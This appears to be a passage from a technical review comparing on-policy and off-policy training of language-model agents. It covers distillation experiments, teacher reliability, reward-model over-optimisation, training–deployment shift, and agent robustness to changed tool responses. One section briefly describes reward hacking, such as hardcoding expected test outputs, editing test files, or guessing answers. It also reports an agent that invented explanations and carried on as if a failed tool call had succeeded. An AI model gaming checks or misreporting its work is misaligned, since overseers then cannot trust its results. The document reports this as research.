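An experiment that isolates the effect of mismatch would keep the tasks, teacher, loss and learning rate fixed and change only the source of the histories. The teacher would give its full next-token distribution after each history. Two groups ran experiments of this kind in 2026, using text without tools, and they disagree about how much the source of the histories matters.

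In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) mainly distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into a 1-billion-parameter one. The tasks covered medicine, science and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They compared student and teacher rollouts, using forward and reverse KL at two learning rates, and trained each combination three times.

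The best average accuracy was 72% with student rollouts and 73% with teacher rollouts. With forward KL, accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% whatever the rollouts and learning rate. With reverse KL, it ranged from 35% to 72% and was higher with student rollouts. Some of the apparent advantage of on-policy data may therefore arise because developers usually combine it with a loss that needs it.

Piskorz and colleagues also tested whether on-policy data prevents forgetting. At the lower learning rate, average performance on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. At the higher rate, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, with only modest differences between student and teacher rollouts. The learning rate also largely determined how many weights changed, and teacher rollouts never changed more weights than student rollouts did under the same settings. These results cast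 doubt on the claim that on-policy data itself prevents forgetting, at least in distillation. They don't directly contradict the results for RL, which has a different training signal.

On-policy data did help students with harder versions of Countdown than they had trained on, under both forms of KL. But that advantage did not reliably last after a further stage of RL.

Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, found a larger effect. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on mathematics with two teachers, of 4 and 8 billion parameters, and applied the loss to either the first 128 or the first 4,096 tokens of each answer. Averaging their results over four benchmarks and both teachers gives these accuracies:

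| Training length | Loss | Teacher histories | Student histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | Forward KL | 30.7% | 29.2% |
| 128 tokens | Reverse KL | 32.8% | 34.5% |
| 4,096 tokens | Forward KL | 31.7% | 35.8% |
| 4,096 tokens | Reverse KL | 33.4% | 36.5% |

With 128 tokens, the two sources of histories performed almost equally overall, because student histories helped under reverse KL and hurt under forward KL. With 4,096 tokens, student histories helped under both, by an average of 3.55 points. The mismatch argument predicts that the benefit will grow with length, because longer student text has more room to depart from the teacher's. This growth is the clearest evidence in these studies that mismatch does some harm.

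Length alone may not explain why the two groups disagree, because Piskorz and colleagues report that their broader conclusions also held on tasks with longer chains of reasoning. The choice of test may also explain the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues used benchmarks separate from their training set, and Piskorz and colleagues also saw an advantage for student rollouts when the test differed from training. If so, the benefit would come partly from better generalization, which the mismatch argument doesn't cover.

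Even where student histories help, they may not be the most compute-efficient way to improve a model. Zhao and colleagues matched training steps, which doesn't account for the computation needed to generate new student histories throughout training. Teacher histories and probabilities can be stored and reused. In one 128-token comparison that matched total computation instead, teacher histories were more efficient. The choice of loss also mattered more than the choice of histories when RL followed. With the 4-billion-parameter teacher and 4,096-token student histories, a student trained with reverse KL fell from about 45% to 36% on a mathematics benchmark during RL, while one trained with forward KL rose from about 40% to 45%.

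Neither experiment included histories from a third source, such as another student of similar ability. If the mismatch argument is right, a student should learn more from its own mistakes than from the same number of another student's. If it learned equally well from both, the benefit would come from practice with mistakes in general, and developers could collect such histories once and reuse them for many models.

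The agent studies lack this control too. Lauffer and colleagues kept the expert and the form of training the same but did not include rollouts started by a different student, and Li and colleagues changed several parts of the training at once. A full version of the experiment with agents would also need the same tools and tool settings in every group.

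## Can the teacher or reward model judge what only the student writes?

Training on its own rollouts exposes a student to its own mistakes, but the model judging those rollouts may never have been trained on such text. DAgger's guarantee assumes an expert who gives good advice after any history the learner reaches. A teacher model has only learned to continue text like its training data, which may include nothing like a weak student's muddled half-solution. Reward models have a similar problem, because developers train them on comparisons of answers from earlier models.

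### Finishing what the student began

One way to test a teacher is to make it complete the student's unfinished solutions. In *O²PD*, a 1.7-billion-parameter student working alone solved 73.8% of problems on the mathematics benchmark MATH500, and a 4-billion-parameter teacher solved 85.8%. The teacher's accuracy fell when it had to continue from the student's text, and fell further as that text got longer.

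Part of this decline is unavoidable. A teacher that received the student's whole solution would have nothing left to write, so it would match the student's score of 73.8%. But a teacher that could always recover from the student's errors would stay near 85.8% until close to the end. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) looked separately at rollouts in which the student went wrong and found that the teacher's accuracy on them dropped markedly as the student's text got longer.

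On-policy distillation uses only the teacher's token probabilities, and these can mislead even when the teacher is much the better problem-solver.

### How a loop can score well

*Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a student starts repeating itself and the teacher's probabilities stay close to the student's throughout. This happens because the teacher predicts the next token, and after a sentence has appeared ten times, an eleventh repetition is likely.

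Suppose the student gives the next repeated token a probability of 0.95 and the teacher gives it 0.97. The advantage is log(0.97/0.95), or about +0.02, so the update makes the repetition slightly more probable. The token that started the loop may have received a large penalty, but it is only one of what may be thousands of tokens in the loop. If the student gave it a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gave it 0.001, its advantage was −4.6. Crediting each token with later disagreements would hardly help, because the later tokens carry almost no penalty. Gu and colleagues saw the same repetition with a method that did count later disagreements.

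Fu and colleagues also found a problem with tokenization. The teacher and student may split the same text into different tokens, so the teacher can give a low probability to the first token of a marker that opens the reasoning, even though it would have produced the same marker using different tokens. Their 7-billion-parameter student initially averaged 28.2% on five mathematics benchmarks. Standard on-policy distillation raised this to 36.4%, and ignoring the problematic markers during distillation raised it to 40.7%.

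The new method compares the two models on the teacher's most probable tokens at each position, instead of only on the token the student sampled. It reached 41.7% without ignoring any markers, so in this experiment fixing the markers could also have produced most of the improvement. The markers explained less of the improvement when the student trained on household tasks as well as mathematics. The standard method then averaged 34.8% on mathematics, or 36.6% with the markers ignored, and the new method averaged 41.7%.

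### Is reverse KL "unhackable"?

Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable", unlike most reward models, because low KL always means "a high probability of desirable behavior from the teacher model's point of view". A student's average total score per rollout is the negative of the reverse KL over whole rollouts, so it can't rise above zero, the score of a perfect copy. The student therefore can't keep raising its average score by finding strange text that the teacher overrates.

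That argument applies only once the student has matched its teacher completely. Until then, a low average penalty is little evidence that the student's answers are right. If a failed rollout of 2,000 tokens has a penalty of 4.6 at the start of a loop and none afterwards, the average is 0.0023 per token. A correct solution can average 0.05 per token, about 20 times as much, because the models differ in wording.

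*DiffGate* (2026) measured the disagreement between a 1.7-billion-parameter student and an 8-billion-parameter teacher. On mathematics, the average disagreement was almost identical for correct and incorrect rollouts. On a coding benchmark, it was 0.551 per token for incorrect programs and 0.478 for correct ones. A randomly chosen incorrect program would show more disagreement than a randomly chosen correct one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

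Training can also lower the KL while making the student worse. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, trained Qwen3 and Phi-4 students only on competition problems they were failing. They tried five kinds of on-policy distillation in eight configurations. The KL kept falling, but accuracy fell in all eight. The same pipeline raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points when the training problems were not concentrated on failures, so the method fails only under some conditions.

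The words "from the teacher model's point of view" matter because a student can move closer to a better model and still get worse. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved by reinforcement learning lost all its gains after distillation from its own earlier version. Distilling it from a 7-billion-parameter teacher in the same family lowered its score to the same level, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the student. This can happen because the update copies the teacher's token probabilities on the student's histories, and those probabilities may have little to do with why the teacher scores higher.

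On-policy distillation can be called "unhackable" in the sense that a student is unlikely to drift towards ever higher scores, as it might with a reward model. But a falling KL isn't evidence that the student is learning the task, so developers need to check its answers separately.

### Which of the teacher's corrections help?

Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, tested the teacher's signal without training on it. They sampled 200 rollouts from the student for each question. At each point where the rollouts branched, they generated more continuations after each candidate token to estimate how often the student would reach a correct answer after choosing it. They compared the direction in which distillation would change the probabilities with the direction that would most increase the student's success. A score of +1 means the two directions agree,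 and −1 means they are opposite.

On reading-comprehension questions, the average score was only about 0.03, with a standard deviation between 0.83 and 0.91. If every score had been +1 or −1, this average would mean that the teacher's corrections were in the right direction about 51% of the time. Such a small advantage can still add up to useful training over many tokens, but most individual corrections are almost as likely to be wrong as right. The size of the disagreement between teacher and student helped little in identifying the useful corrections.

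The scores were higher on incorrect rollouts than on correct ones, averaging 0.058 and 0.001 respectively for the 1.7-billion-parameter student on reading comprehension. Differences in sampling may explain why this seems to contradict the evidence that teachers become unreliable when students go wrong. Armandpour and colleagues could only score branching points where the choice of token changed the student's chance of success, which excludes points where every token leads to failure. Their questions also had to produce both correct and incorrect rollouts, whereas Yang and colleagues chose problems that the student was failing. A teacher may therefore be most useful after a mistake the student can still recover from, and of little use once recovery is impossible.

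Researchers also disagree about whether the KL between teacher and student rises or falls over a rollout. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) found that it rises, and that training only on late segments can leave a student worse than it started. *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) used prompts from the same collection and found that it falls, although the teacher remained very uncertain on incorrect rollouts. The results may differ because the studies used different models. Either way, the KL is a poor measure of how far to trust the teacher.

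Several remedies limit where the teacher's scores count. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* stops each rollout early and reports matching full distillation with 2 to 47 times less training computation. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* uses the whole rollout if the student succeeds and only its beginning if the student fails. *DiffGate* uses the teacher only on failed rollouts, which is nearly the reverse. The last two rules could be compatible, since the most useful corrections may lie near the beginning of failed rollouts.

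Developers can also prepare the teacher for the student's writing before distillation. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) first trains the teacher, with a verifiable reward, to reach correct answers from the student's partial solutions, and then runs ordinary on-policy distillation. The student changes during distillation, though, so the teacher will have practised on mistakes from an earlier version of the student.

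### Letting the teacher write part of the rollout

Another option is to keep the student from straying so far. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpolated Policy Distillation*, draw each token of a rollout from a mixture of the two models,

m(a | h) = (1 − ρ) · π_θ(a | h) + ρ · π_T(a | h),

where ρ is the teacher's share, usually 0.1. With ρ = 0 this is on-policy distillation, and with ρ = 1 the teacher writes everything. Recall the student that searches with probability 0.001 after a history where the teacher searches with probability 0.9. The mixture searches with probability 0.0909, or about once in 11 visits instead of once in 1,000.

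Running the teacher once for every token would be slow. Shi and colleagues instead let the student draft a block of tokens, which the teacher scores in one pass. The software keeps each drafted token with probability min(1, m/π_θ). At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the block and replaces the rejected token with one drawn from those to which the teacher gives a higher probability than the student does. The final text follows the mixture exactly. On average, the software replaces a fraction ρ·D of the tokens, where D is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. If D is 0.5 and ρ is 0.1, it replaces one token in 20, which is still 50 changes in a 1,000-token solution.

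In an early version, Shi and colleagues had a mixture of the student and teacher write the rollouts, but kept the loss, data and number of training steps of standard on-policy distillation. With the mixture, a 0.6-billion-parameter student learned school mathematics faster and reached a clearly higher accuracy. If training on the student's exact histories were all that mattered, the mixture should have done worse. However, it used more teacher computation per step.

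Wu and colleagues switch control between the student and the teacher. The student writes until it picks a token outside the teacher's K most probable ones. The teacher then writes until it produces a token among the student's K most probable. Training uses reverse KL on the student's tokens and forward KL on the teacher's. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, this method beat on-policy distillation by 3.28 percentage points on average, and after 60 steps it had passed the accuracy that on-policy distillation reached in 279. The method changes both the loss and the rollouts, so the gain could come from either or both. The switching rule can catch the token that starts a loop, but once the loop is under way, the teacher also ranks the repeated tokens highly, so the rule doesn't switch control to the teacher.

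### Following the student between actions or within them

An agent's text has two levels, the history and the current action, which the model writes token by token. On-policy distillation takes both from the student, so if the student has begun a command that will open the wrong file, the teacher can only score continuations of that command.

Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, varied the two levels separately. Teacher and student started as the same model, but the teacher also received written guidance on how to solve the tasks. In all four versions the student learned to match the teacher's token probabilities, with the same loss and number of examples. The tasks were answering questions with data tools (ToolQA), office work (OfficeBench), household chores in a text simulation (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). These are the success rates for Qwen3-14B:

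| History written by | Current action written by | ToolQA | OfficeBench | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 19.8% | 7.8% | 42.3% | 9.1% |
| Teacher | Teacher | 84.9% | 75.2% | 72.1% | 75.6% |
| Student | Teacher | 85.2% | 77.5% | 74.5% | 79.4% |
| Teacher | Student | 84.3% | 74.8% | 72.6% | 76.0% |
| Student | Student | 79.1% | 70.9% | 67.8% | 67.9% |

Across three models and four tasks, replacing the teacher's histories with the student's raised the success rate by an average of 2.1 points when the teacher wrote the current action, but lowered it by 5.8 points when the student did. Fully on-policy training came last in all 12 cases. DAgger's arrangement, which combines student histories with complete teacher actions, was usually the best.

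Gao and colleagues looked for the reasons in the training data. About 83% to 85% of the student's histories contained an uncorrected error, compared with 14% to 19% of the teacher's, so student histories gave the teacher many more chances to show how to recover. The teacher made better use of these chances when it wrote its actions from scratch. With Qwen3-14B, Gao and colleagues judged 83.8% of those actions appropriate, compared with 60.2% when the teacher had to continue from the student's reasoning and half of the student's command.

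Fully on-policy examples were still useful in a mixture. With Qwen3-14B, equal shares of all four kinds of example beat the best single kind by 0.5 to 3.3 points. Starting with more of the teacher's own examples and shifting toward fully on-policy ones worked better still, presumably because the teacher can make better use of the beginnings a stronger student writes. The study covers only teachers that share the student's weights, and the student's histories might differ more from those of a larger teacher from another family.

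*Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* uses the arrangement in the fourth row of results, where the student generates new actions from recorded teacher histories. This avoids running the tools during training, and it helps most when the teacher is much stronger than the student. But the student then practises mainly on situations the teacher reached, which contain few of the student's own mistakes.

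### Why reward models fail as the policy improves

A reward model in RLHF can fail more severely than a teacher, because training searches for whatever gets a high score. The best policy under the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by exp(r/κ), then rescales. Suppose one kind of bad answer has a probability of 0.0001 under the reference model, the reward model mistakenly scores it 5 points above all the others, and κ is 0.5. The multiplier is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the bad answer ends up with a probability of about 69%.

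Annotators could hardly have prevented this, because in comparing 10,000 pairs of answers they would have seen that kind of answer only about twice. Doubling the penalty strength κ to 1 reduces the bad answer's probability to about 1.5%, but it also holds back improvements that the reward model scores correctly.

The standard demonstration of over-optimisation is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). A large reward model took the place of human judges, and smaller reward models learned from its comparisons. As policies trained against a smaller model, their score from that model kept rising, while the score from the large one rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the large model's score, counted from the starting policy, roughly followed

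d · (c₁ − c₂ log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and c₁ and c₂ are constants. On this curve, a policy that moves about 2.7 times as far as the best point loses the whole gain.

New comparisons correct the specific errors that training has exposed. In the example above, the bad answer made up two of the first 20,000 answers but would make up about 14,000 of the next 20,000, so annotators would notice it at once. For this reason, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) collected new comparisons every week using the latest versions of Meta's chat model. As in DAgger, the data has to come from the current policy, but here it is used to retrain the reward model. The retrained reward model will have other errors, which the next round of training may expose.

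### Checks that don't depend on familiar text

A unit test has no training distribution, so it can check a program unlike any written before by running it and comparing the output with the expected result. A rollout that loops until it runs out of space fails. In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026), agents trained to repair code by token-level distillation produced substantially fewer correct repairs than a GRPO baseline, with either forward or reverse KL.

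A check can accept bad work if it doesn't test everything that matters. If a test suite tries three inputs, a program that stores the three expected outputs will pass. An agent that can edit the test file may pass by changing the tests. A check that looks only at the final answer to a mathematics problem will accept a correct guess that follows invalid reasoning. Reinforcement learning makes such behavior more likely whenever it passes the check, and a model that learns it may also behave worse on other tasks. New samples can reveal a loophole, but someone then has to rewrite the check.

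Checks and teachers can also compensate for each other's weaknesses. In *DiffGate*, the check identifies which rollouts need correcting, and the teacher's probabilities determine how each token should change. Chen and colleagues use a stronger model to correct the student's rollouts, but they reward the student using a rule-based check of the finished rollout instead of training it to match the stronger model, because the corrections may be wrong. A bad correction therefore earns a reward only if the final answer still passes the check.

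## What does sampling from the model leave unchanged?

A good teacher or a reliable check improves feedback only on rollouts from the training environment. After release, people give the agent other tasks and connect it to other tools. The formula for the probability of a rollout shows how much of this difference between training and use on-policy training can remove.

### Tasks, actions and observations

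Recall that the probability of a rollout combines the task distribution q, the policy π and the environment Env:

P(rollout) = q(x) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) · Env(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ).

Deployment and training each have their own version of q, π and Env. Dividing one product by the other and taking the logarithm gives a sum:

log(P_dep / P_train) = log(q_dep / q_train) + Σₜ log(π_dep / π_train) + Σₜ log(Env_dep / Env_train).

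The average of the left side over deployment rollouts is the KL divergence between deployment and training. Averaging the right side gives

KL(P_dep ‖ P_train) = KL(q_dep ‖ q_train)
 + Σₜ E_dep[ KL(π_dep(· | hₜ) ‖ π_train(· | hₜ)) ]
 + Σₜ E_dep[ KL(Env_dep(· | hₜ, aₜ) ‖ Env_train(· | hₜ, aₜ)) ].

This follows directly from the chain rule for KL divergence, and theorists have long used special cases of it. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) compares two policies in one environment, so the environment's probabilities cancel and only the action sum remains. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares two environments under one policy, so the policy's probabilities cancel. It also adds a term for differences in the reward, which the formula above omits.

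If the deployed policy produced the training rollouts, π_dep and π_train are the same and the action sum is zero. (In practice, stale weights and new sampling settings keep it slightly above zero.) The task term remains because it doesn't contain the policy. The observation sum also remains because it compares the two environments after the same history and action, but its size depends on which histories and actions the policy produces. For example, an unreliable tool adds nothing to the sum if the agent never calls it.

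In their experiments with DAgger for software agents, Li and colleagues trained on tasks from one collection, SWE-Gym, and tested on another, SWE-bench Verified, but used the same agent program, tools and execution environment for both. The agent saw unfamiliar files in the test because the tasks came with different code, which is a change in the formula's q. A test with a different search tool would have changed Env as well.

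### A tool that times out

Suppose that deployment differs from training in only one respect. A tool times out in 0.1% of calls in training and 5% in deployment, and each call is independent of the others. For an agent that makes 50 calls, the chance of at least one timeout is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5% in training and 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92% in deployment.

The chance of two or more is about 0.12% in training and 72% in deployment. Each call adds

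0.05 · log(0.05/0.001) + 0.95 · log(0.95/0.999) ≈ 0.148

to the observation sum, so 50 calls add about 7.4. The unit is the nat, because the logarithms are natural. A divergence of 7.4 nats means that a typical deployment rollout is about 1,600 times as probable in deployment as in training. Every action in the example came from the right policy, in training and in deployment.

Suppose the deployed tool can also return a message about a usage limit, which the training tool never returned. Env_train gives this message zero probability, so the log-ratio and the whole divergence are infinite, even if the message appears only once in a million calls. A response that occurs only in training, however, leaves the divergence finite.

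In *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020) rely on the same asymmetry. They train a policy in a source environment, such as a simulator, for use in a target environment that responds differently to the policy's actions. They assume that anything that can happen in the target can also happen in the source, but they don't assume the reverse. Without this assumption, the best policy for the target might depend on behaviour that the policy can't practise in the source.

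Their method adds log(p_target / p_source) to the reward at each step, where p_target and p_source are the probabilities of the observed next state in the target and the source. If a wall blocks a path in the target but not in the source, a policy that takes the path in training receives a large penalty and learns to go around. Estimating the correction requires some experience from the target, because the wall never appears in source rollouts.

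### Why more rollouts do not help

Collecting more rollouts gives a more accurate picture of the training distribution but doesn't change it. In the timeout example, 10,000 training rollouts contain about 500 timeouts, so the agent gets some practice with them. But only about 12 of those rollouts contain more than one timeout, compared with about 7,200 out of 10,000 in deployment. The message about the usage limit never appears in training, however long the training runs.

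The update rule has the same limit. In its basic form, which Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, use as their starting point, the gradient of the expected reward is

E[ R(rollout) · Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | hₜ) ].

Neither q nor Env appears in the sum, because neither depends on the network's weights θ. The reward can only make actions more or less probable after the histories that occurred.

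Software has to enforce this because a rollout reaches the trainer as one sequence containing both the model's tokens and the tools' tokens. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained models to use a search engine, which it treated as part of the environment. It masked out tokens from retrieved pages, so the loss was computed only on tokens the model wrote, and applied the same mask to the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

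The masked text stays in the context, so the model can still read it. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, explains that without the mask the model would learn to predict the rows a query returns and so memorise the contents of the training databases. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends that the training program stop with an error if the mask and the tokens differ in length, or if the mask excludes every token.

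The mask also improved results in one small test. In *ZeroSearch* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 36.1 on seven question-answering benchmarks with the mask and 34.5 without it.

The gap would remain without masking, because the model would then learn to predict the training tool's output, which still wouldn't include the message about the usage limit. Training may change how the model replies to that message, because the same weights produce all its replies, but no reward in training depends on whether that change is good or bad.

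### How one observation affects later turns

An unusual observation stays in the agent's history after the tool recovers. If the tenth of 50 calls times out, the agent chooses the remaining 40 with the timeout in its context. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) call such shifts "cascading" and contrast them with shifts in a model that handles each input separately, where one strange input affects only one answer.

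In the timeout example, only 5% of deployment calls time out, but about 65% of histories contain at least one timeout, averaged over the 50 points just after a call. The same average in training is 2.5%.

The chain rule counts each timeout only once, when it occurs. The agent's later actions add nothing, because the action sum compares π_dep with π_train after the same history, and the two are the same model. This holds even after a history the model has never encountered, so an action sum of zero doesn't show that the agent can choose a good next action.

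Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, studied the possible cost of these later effects for chat models that practise with a simulated user. They separate policy-induced shift from a "simulator-induced" one, which corresponds to the observation sum. For a fixed policy in a conversation of H turns, they prove that

|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R_max · Σᵢ (H − i) · δᵢ,  with i running from 0 to H − 1.

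J is the expected total reward, R_max is the largest reward or penalty possible in one turn, and δᵢ is the average difference between the real and simulated user's reply probabilities at turn i. The bound includes the factor H − i because an early difference can affect every later turn. If δ is the same at every turn, the bound grows with the square of H, like the bound for behaviour cloning.

The theorem gives only an upper bound on the loss, and often a loose one. In the timeout example, δ is |0.05 − 0.001| + |0.95 − 0.999| = 0.098. With H = 50, the bound is about 125 · R_max, but two policies' total rewards over 50 turns can't differ by more than 100 · R_max, so the theorem is consistent with any loss from none to complete failure.

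### Simulators and robots

Robotics researchers call this problem the gap between simulation and reality. They train a robot's policy in a simulator, where falls do no damage, and then run it on a machine whose motors and sensors behave differently. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) distinguishes gaps in the available actions, in the state that follows an action, in what the policy observes, and in the reward. All four have equivalents for software agents. A deployed tool may reject a command that the training version accepted, carry it out differently, or return the same result in another format. Users may also want something that the training reward didn't measure.

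*What Went Wrong?* (2023) compares rollouts of the same policy in simulation and reality, so any difference comes from the environment. It measures the gap by summing the distances between the simulated and real states over time. This is natural when the states are positions and speeds, and a small error in a simulated motor often produces a small distance. Text has no equally obvious measure of distance. Counting the words that differ would put "file deleted" close to "file not deleted", and could put two error messages with the same meaning far apart.

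The theory of interactive imitation mostly concerns a different gap. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that learns to drive from recordings of human drivers and receives its own previous action as an input. Drivers who are braking usually keep braking for a moment, so the car learns to repeat its last action. If it then brakes by mistake, it keeps braking. This gap comes from the change of driver, since the road and the traffic lights work just as they did in the recordings.

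Spencer and colleagues divide such problems into three regimes:

- **Easy:** The learner can represent the expert's policy. With enough recorded data, behaviour cloning recovers it.
- **Goldilocks:** The learner can't represent the expert's policy, but it visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does. Cloning then has an excess cost of at most TCuε, or T²ε if that is smaller. Here T is the number of steps, ε the error rate on the expert's states and u the largest cost of one error. A learner with a simulator can remove the factor C by giving more weight to recorded states that it visits more often than the expert, without asking the expert anything new.
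- **Hard:** The learner can't represent the expert's policy, and it reaches some states that the expert never visits. It then needs the expert's advice in those states.

They found that cloning from 25 demonstrations usually came close to the expert's performance on seven standard control tasks. They concluded that these benchmarks belong to the easy regime and are a poor test of the errors that robots accumulate in practice.

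All three regimes assume one environment, and the method for the Goldilocks regime needs an accurate simulator of it. But the ratio of visits also helps in thinking about environment shift, if deployment takes the place of the learner and training takes the place of the expert. For a single timeout, the ratio is 0.05/0.001 = 50, and a developer who knew the deployment rate could give more weight to the training examples with timeouts. The message about the usage limit never appears in training, so its ratio is infinite and the developer has no examples to reweight.

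In the hard regime, the learner can still query the expert about new states it reaches in training, but none of those states contains the usage-limit message.

### When a large divergence does no harm

KL divergence between the tool responses in training and deployment is a poor predictor of how much an agent's performance will drop. If a training tool returns "request timed out" and the deployed tool returns "no response after 30 seconds", the divergence is infinite, but the messages mean nearly the same thing in English, so a language model will probably respond to them in the same way.

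The effect also depends on how the agent handles timeouts. Suppose one agent fails if any of its 50 calls times out and otherwise succeeds. Its success rate falls from 95% in training to 8% in deployment. Another agent repeats any call that times out and loses two or three turns on average. The divergence over 50 calls is 7.4 nats for both agents.

A larger divergence can even do less damage. Suppose the deployed tool still times out in 5% of calls overall, but the timeouts come from outages, so every call fails in 5% of rollouts and none fail in the rest. The divergence from training rises to about 17 nats, because 50 timeouts in a row are almost impossible in training. Yet the agent that fails at the first timeout now succeeds 95% of the time, as it did in training.

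Experiments by Wang and colleagues show a similar mismatch. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model either on fixed conversations or through live practice with another language model prompted, but not trained, to act as the user. Live practice removed the policy-induced shift, but the simulated user tended to accept bad answers. This kind of simulator was good enough for mathematics conversations, where accuracy was 85.0% with fixed conversations and 89.3% with live practice, although the second figure varied by several points between runs. On document editing, it was harmful, and the score for overlap with the intended text fell from 33.8 with fixed conversations to 26.1 with live practice, below the untrained model's 32.2.

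Another objection is that the formula compares deployment only with the rollouts used in reinforcement learning or distillation, although the model had already been trained on a vast amount of text. That text probably includes error messages, complaints about usage limits and advice on dealing with both, so an observation missing from every rollout may still be familiar, especially if reinforcement learning causes little forgetting. In tests by Xi and colleagues, eight of ten agents trained in a single environment also improved on average in four others, where much of what they observed had never appeared in their rollouts.

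This objection limits what we can predict from the divergence, but the model still needs the practice it missed. It may have read that a program should wait before retrying a failed call, but not have learned to do so during a long task. Reinforcement learning may also have strengthened a conflicting habit, such as calling the tool again immediately, if this always worked in training.

The model may also adapt during the task without any change to its weights. If a tool reports that an identifier is out of date and supplies the new one, the agent can use it. Other observations are less helpful. Lv and colleagues point out that an agent has to distinguish a failure that calls for another approach from one that makes the task impossible. A timeout with no further detail could be either, so the agent has to decide how often to retry, and it gets little practice at this if a training tool fails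 only once in 1,000 calls.

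## What happens when a tool answers in a way never seen in training?

The formula for rollouts doesn't predict whether an agent will cope with an unfamiliar tool response or fail because of it. Lv and colleagues tested this by training agents with one fixed set of tools and then changing the tools, their responses or the users' requests. They call the setting OpenAgent, short for "Tool-Use Agent in Open-World". They controlled everything the agents encountered in this training, so they could ensure that it included none of the test changes.

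### The closed training environment

The agents answer questions about places in Beijing. They have 12 tools, which look up coordinates, phone numbers, names, districts, categories and ticket prices, or calculate distances. A question can take up to six tool calls. For example, to find the phone number of a named place, an agent has to look up its coordinates and then use them to get the number. Random strings replace the real names and phone numbers so that the agents can't answer from memory. The training and test questions concern different places.

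Both agents started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One learned by SFT on recorded successful rollouts, and the other by GRPO with a reward of 0.8 × accuracy + 0.2 × format score. Lv and colleagues used 6,050 training samples and trained each agent until its performance levelled off in the closed environment. On the 880 test samples, with nothing changed, the untrained model scored 29.3%, the SFT agent 82.3% and the RL agent 91.4%.

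Lv and colleagues distinguish four kinds of shift:

- Query shift changes how users phrase their requests.
- Tool shift changes the tools' names, descriptions, rules or dependencies on each other.
- Observation shift changes what the tools return.
- Domain shift changes all of these at once. The test moves from places in Beijing to medical registration but keeps the same underlying steps.

In the notation for rollouts, query shift belongs to q and observation shift to Env, neither of which the agent's own sampling can correct.

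### Five changes to a tool's response

In the format test, the location arrived as a short phrase, "location is 116.35,40.22", instead of in the structured format from training. In the other four tests, Lv and colleagues changed one tool at a time, repeating each test with the distance calculator, the coordinate lookup and the tool for adult ticket prices. Averaging over the three tools gives these accuracies:

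| Tool response | Untrained | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29.3% | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Different format | 29.3% | 82.2% | 90.5% |
| Explicit error | 22.2% | 55.3% | 67.7% |
| Empty result | 19.8% | 55.2% | 62.5% |
| Instruction to use another value | 29.5% | 57.6% | 83.7% |
| Instruction to use another tool | 23.1% | 57.3% | 89.1% |

The new format did almost no harm, as one might expect of a phrase that any model can read.

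The explicit error was a message that the tool was unavailable, although another tool could do the same job. Both agents lost more than 20 points. These averages understate the damage, because many questions don't need the failing tool. When the distance calculator failed, the SFT agent's overall score fell by 23.5 points. Distance questions make up about 28% of the dataset, so the agent probably got most of them wrong.

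An empty result came with no warning that anything had gone wrong. The RL agent still scored higher than the SFT agent, but it kept 68% of its original accuracy, about the same as the SFT agent's 67%.

In the next test, the tool rejected an input and supplied the correct one. For example, the distance calculator replied that it now required mode 3 instead of mode 2. In one rollout, the RL agent repeated the call with mode 3, while the SFT agent acknowledged the change, made up an explanation of what mode 3 meant and looked up the name of a place instead. Across the test, the RL agent's performance did not drop with two of the tools but fell to 68.5% with the distance calculator, even though the agent switched to the new value at once.

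The difference between the agents was largest when the failed tool named a replacement. The RL agent's average number of calls per task rose from 2.7 to 3.1, consistent with trying the old tool and then the new one. The SFT agent's average stayed at 2.9, and in example rollouts it sometimes carried on as if the failed call had succeeded.

These differences don't all come from on-policy training. The RL agent had some practice with error messages, because the environment returned a basic error code when it made a bad call in training. The SFT data contained only successful runs. Both kinds of instruction arrived inside error messages. The RL agent had no such practice with empty results, and after those it kept only a slightly larger share of its accuracy than the SFT agent did. Empty results also offer less guidance than instructions, but so do plain errors, and after plain errors the RL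 agent kept 74% of its accuracy compared with the SFT agent's 67%.

### New names, new rules and forbidden tools

Lv and colleagues also changed the tools themselves. These accuracies are again averages over the altered tools, except for the last row, which comes from a single test:

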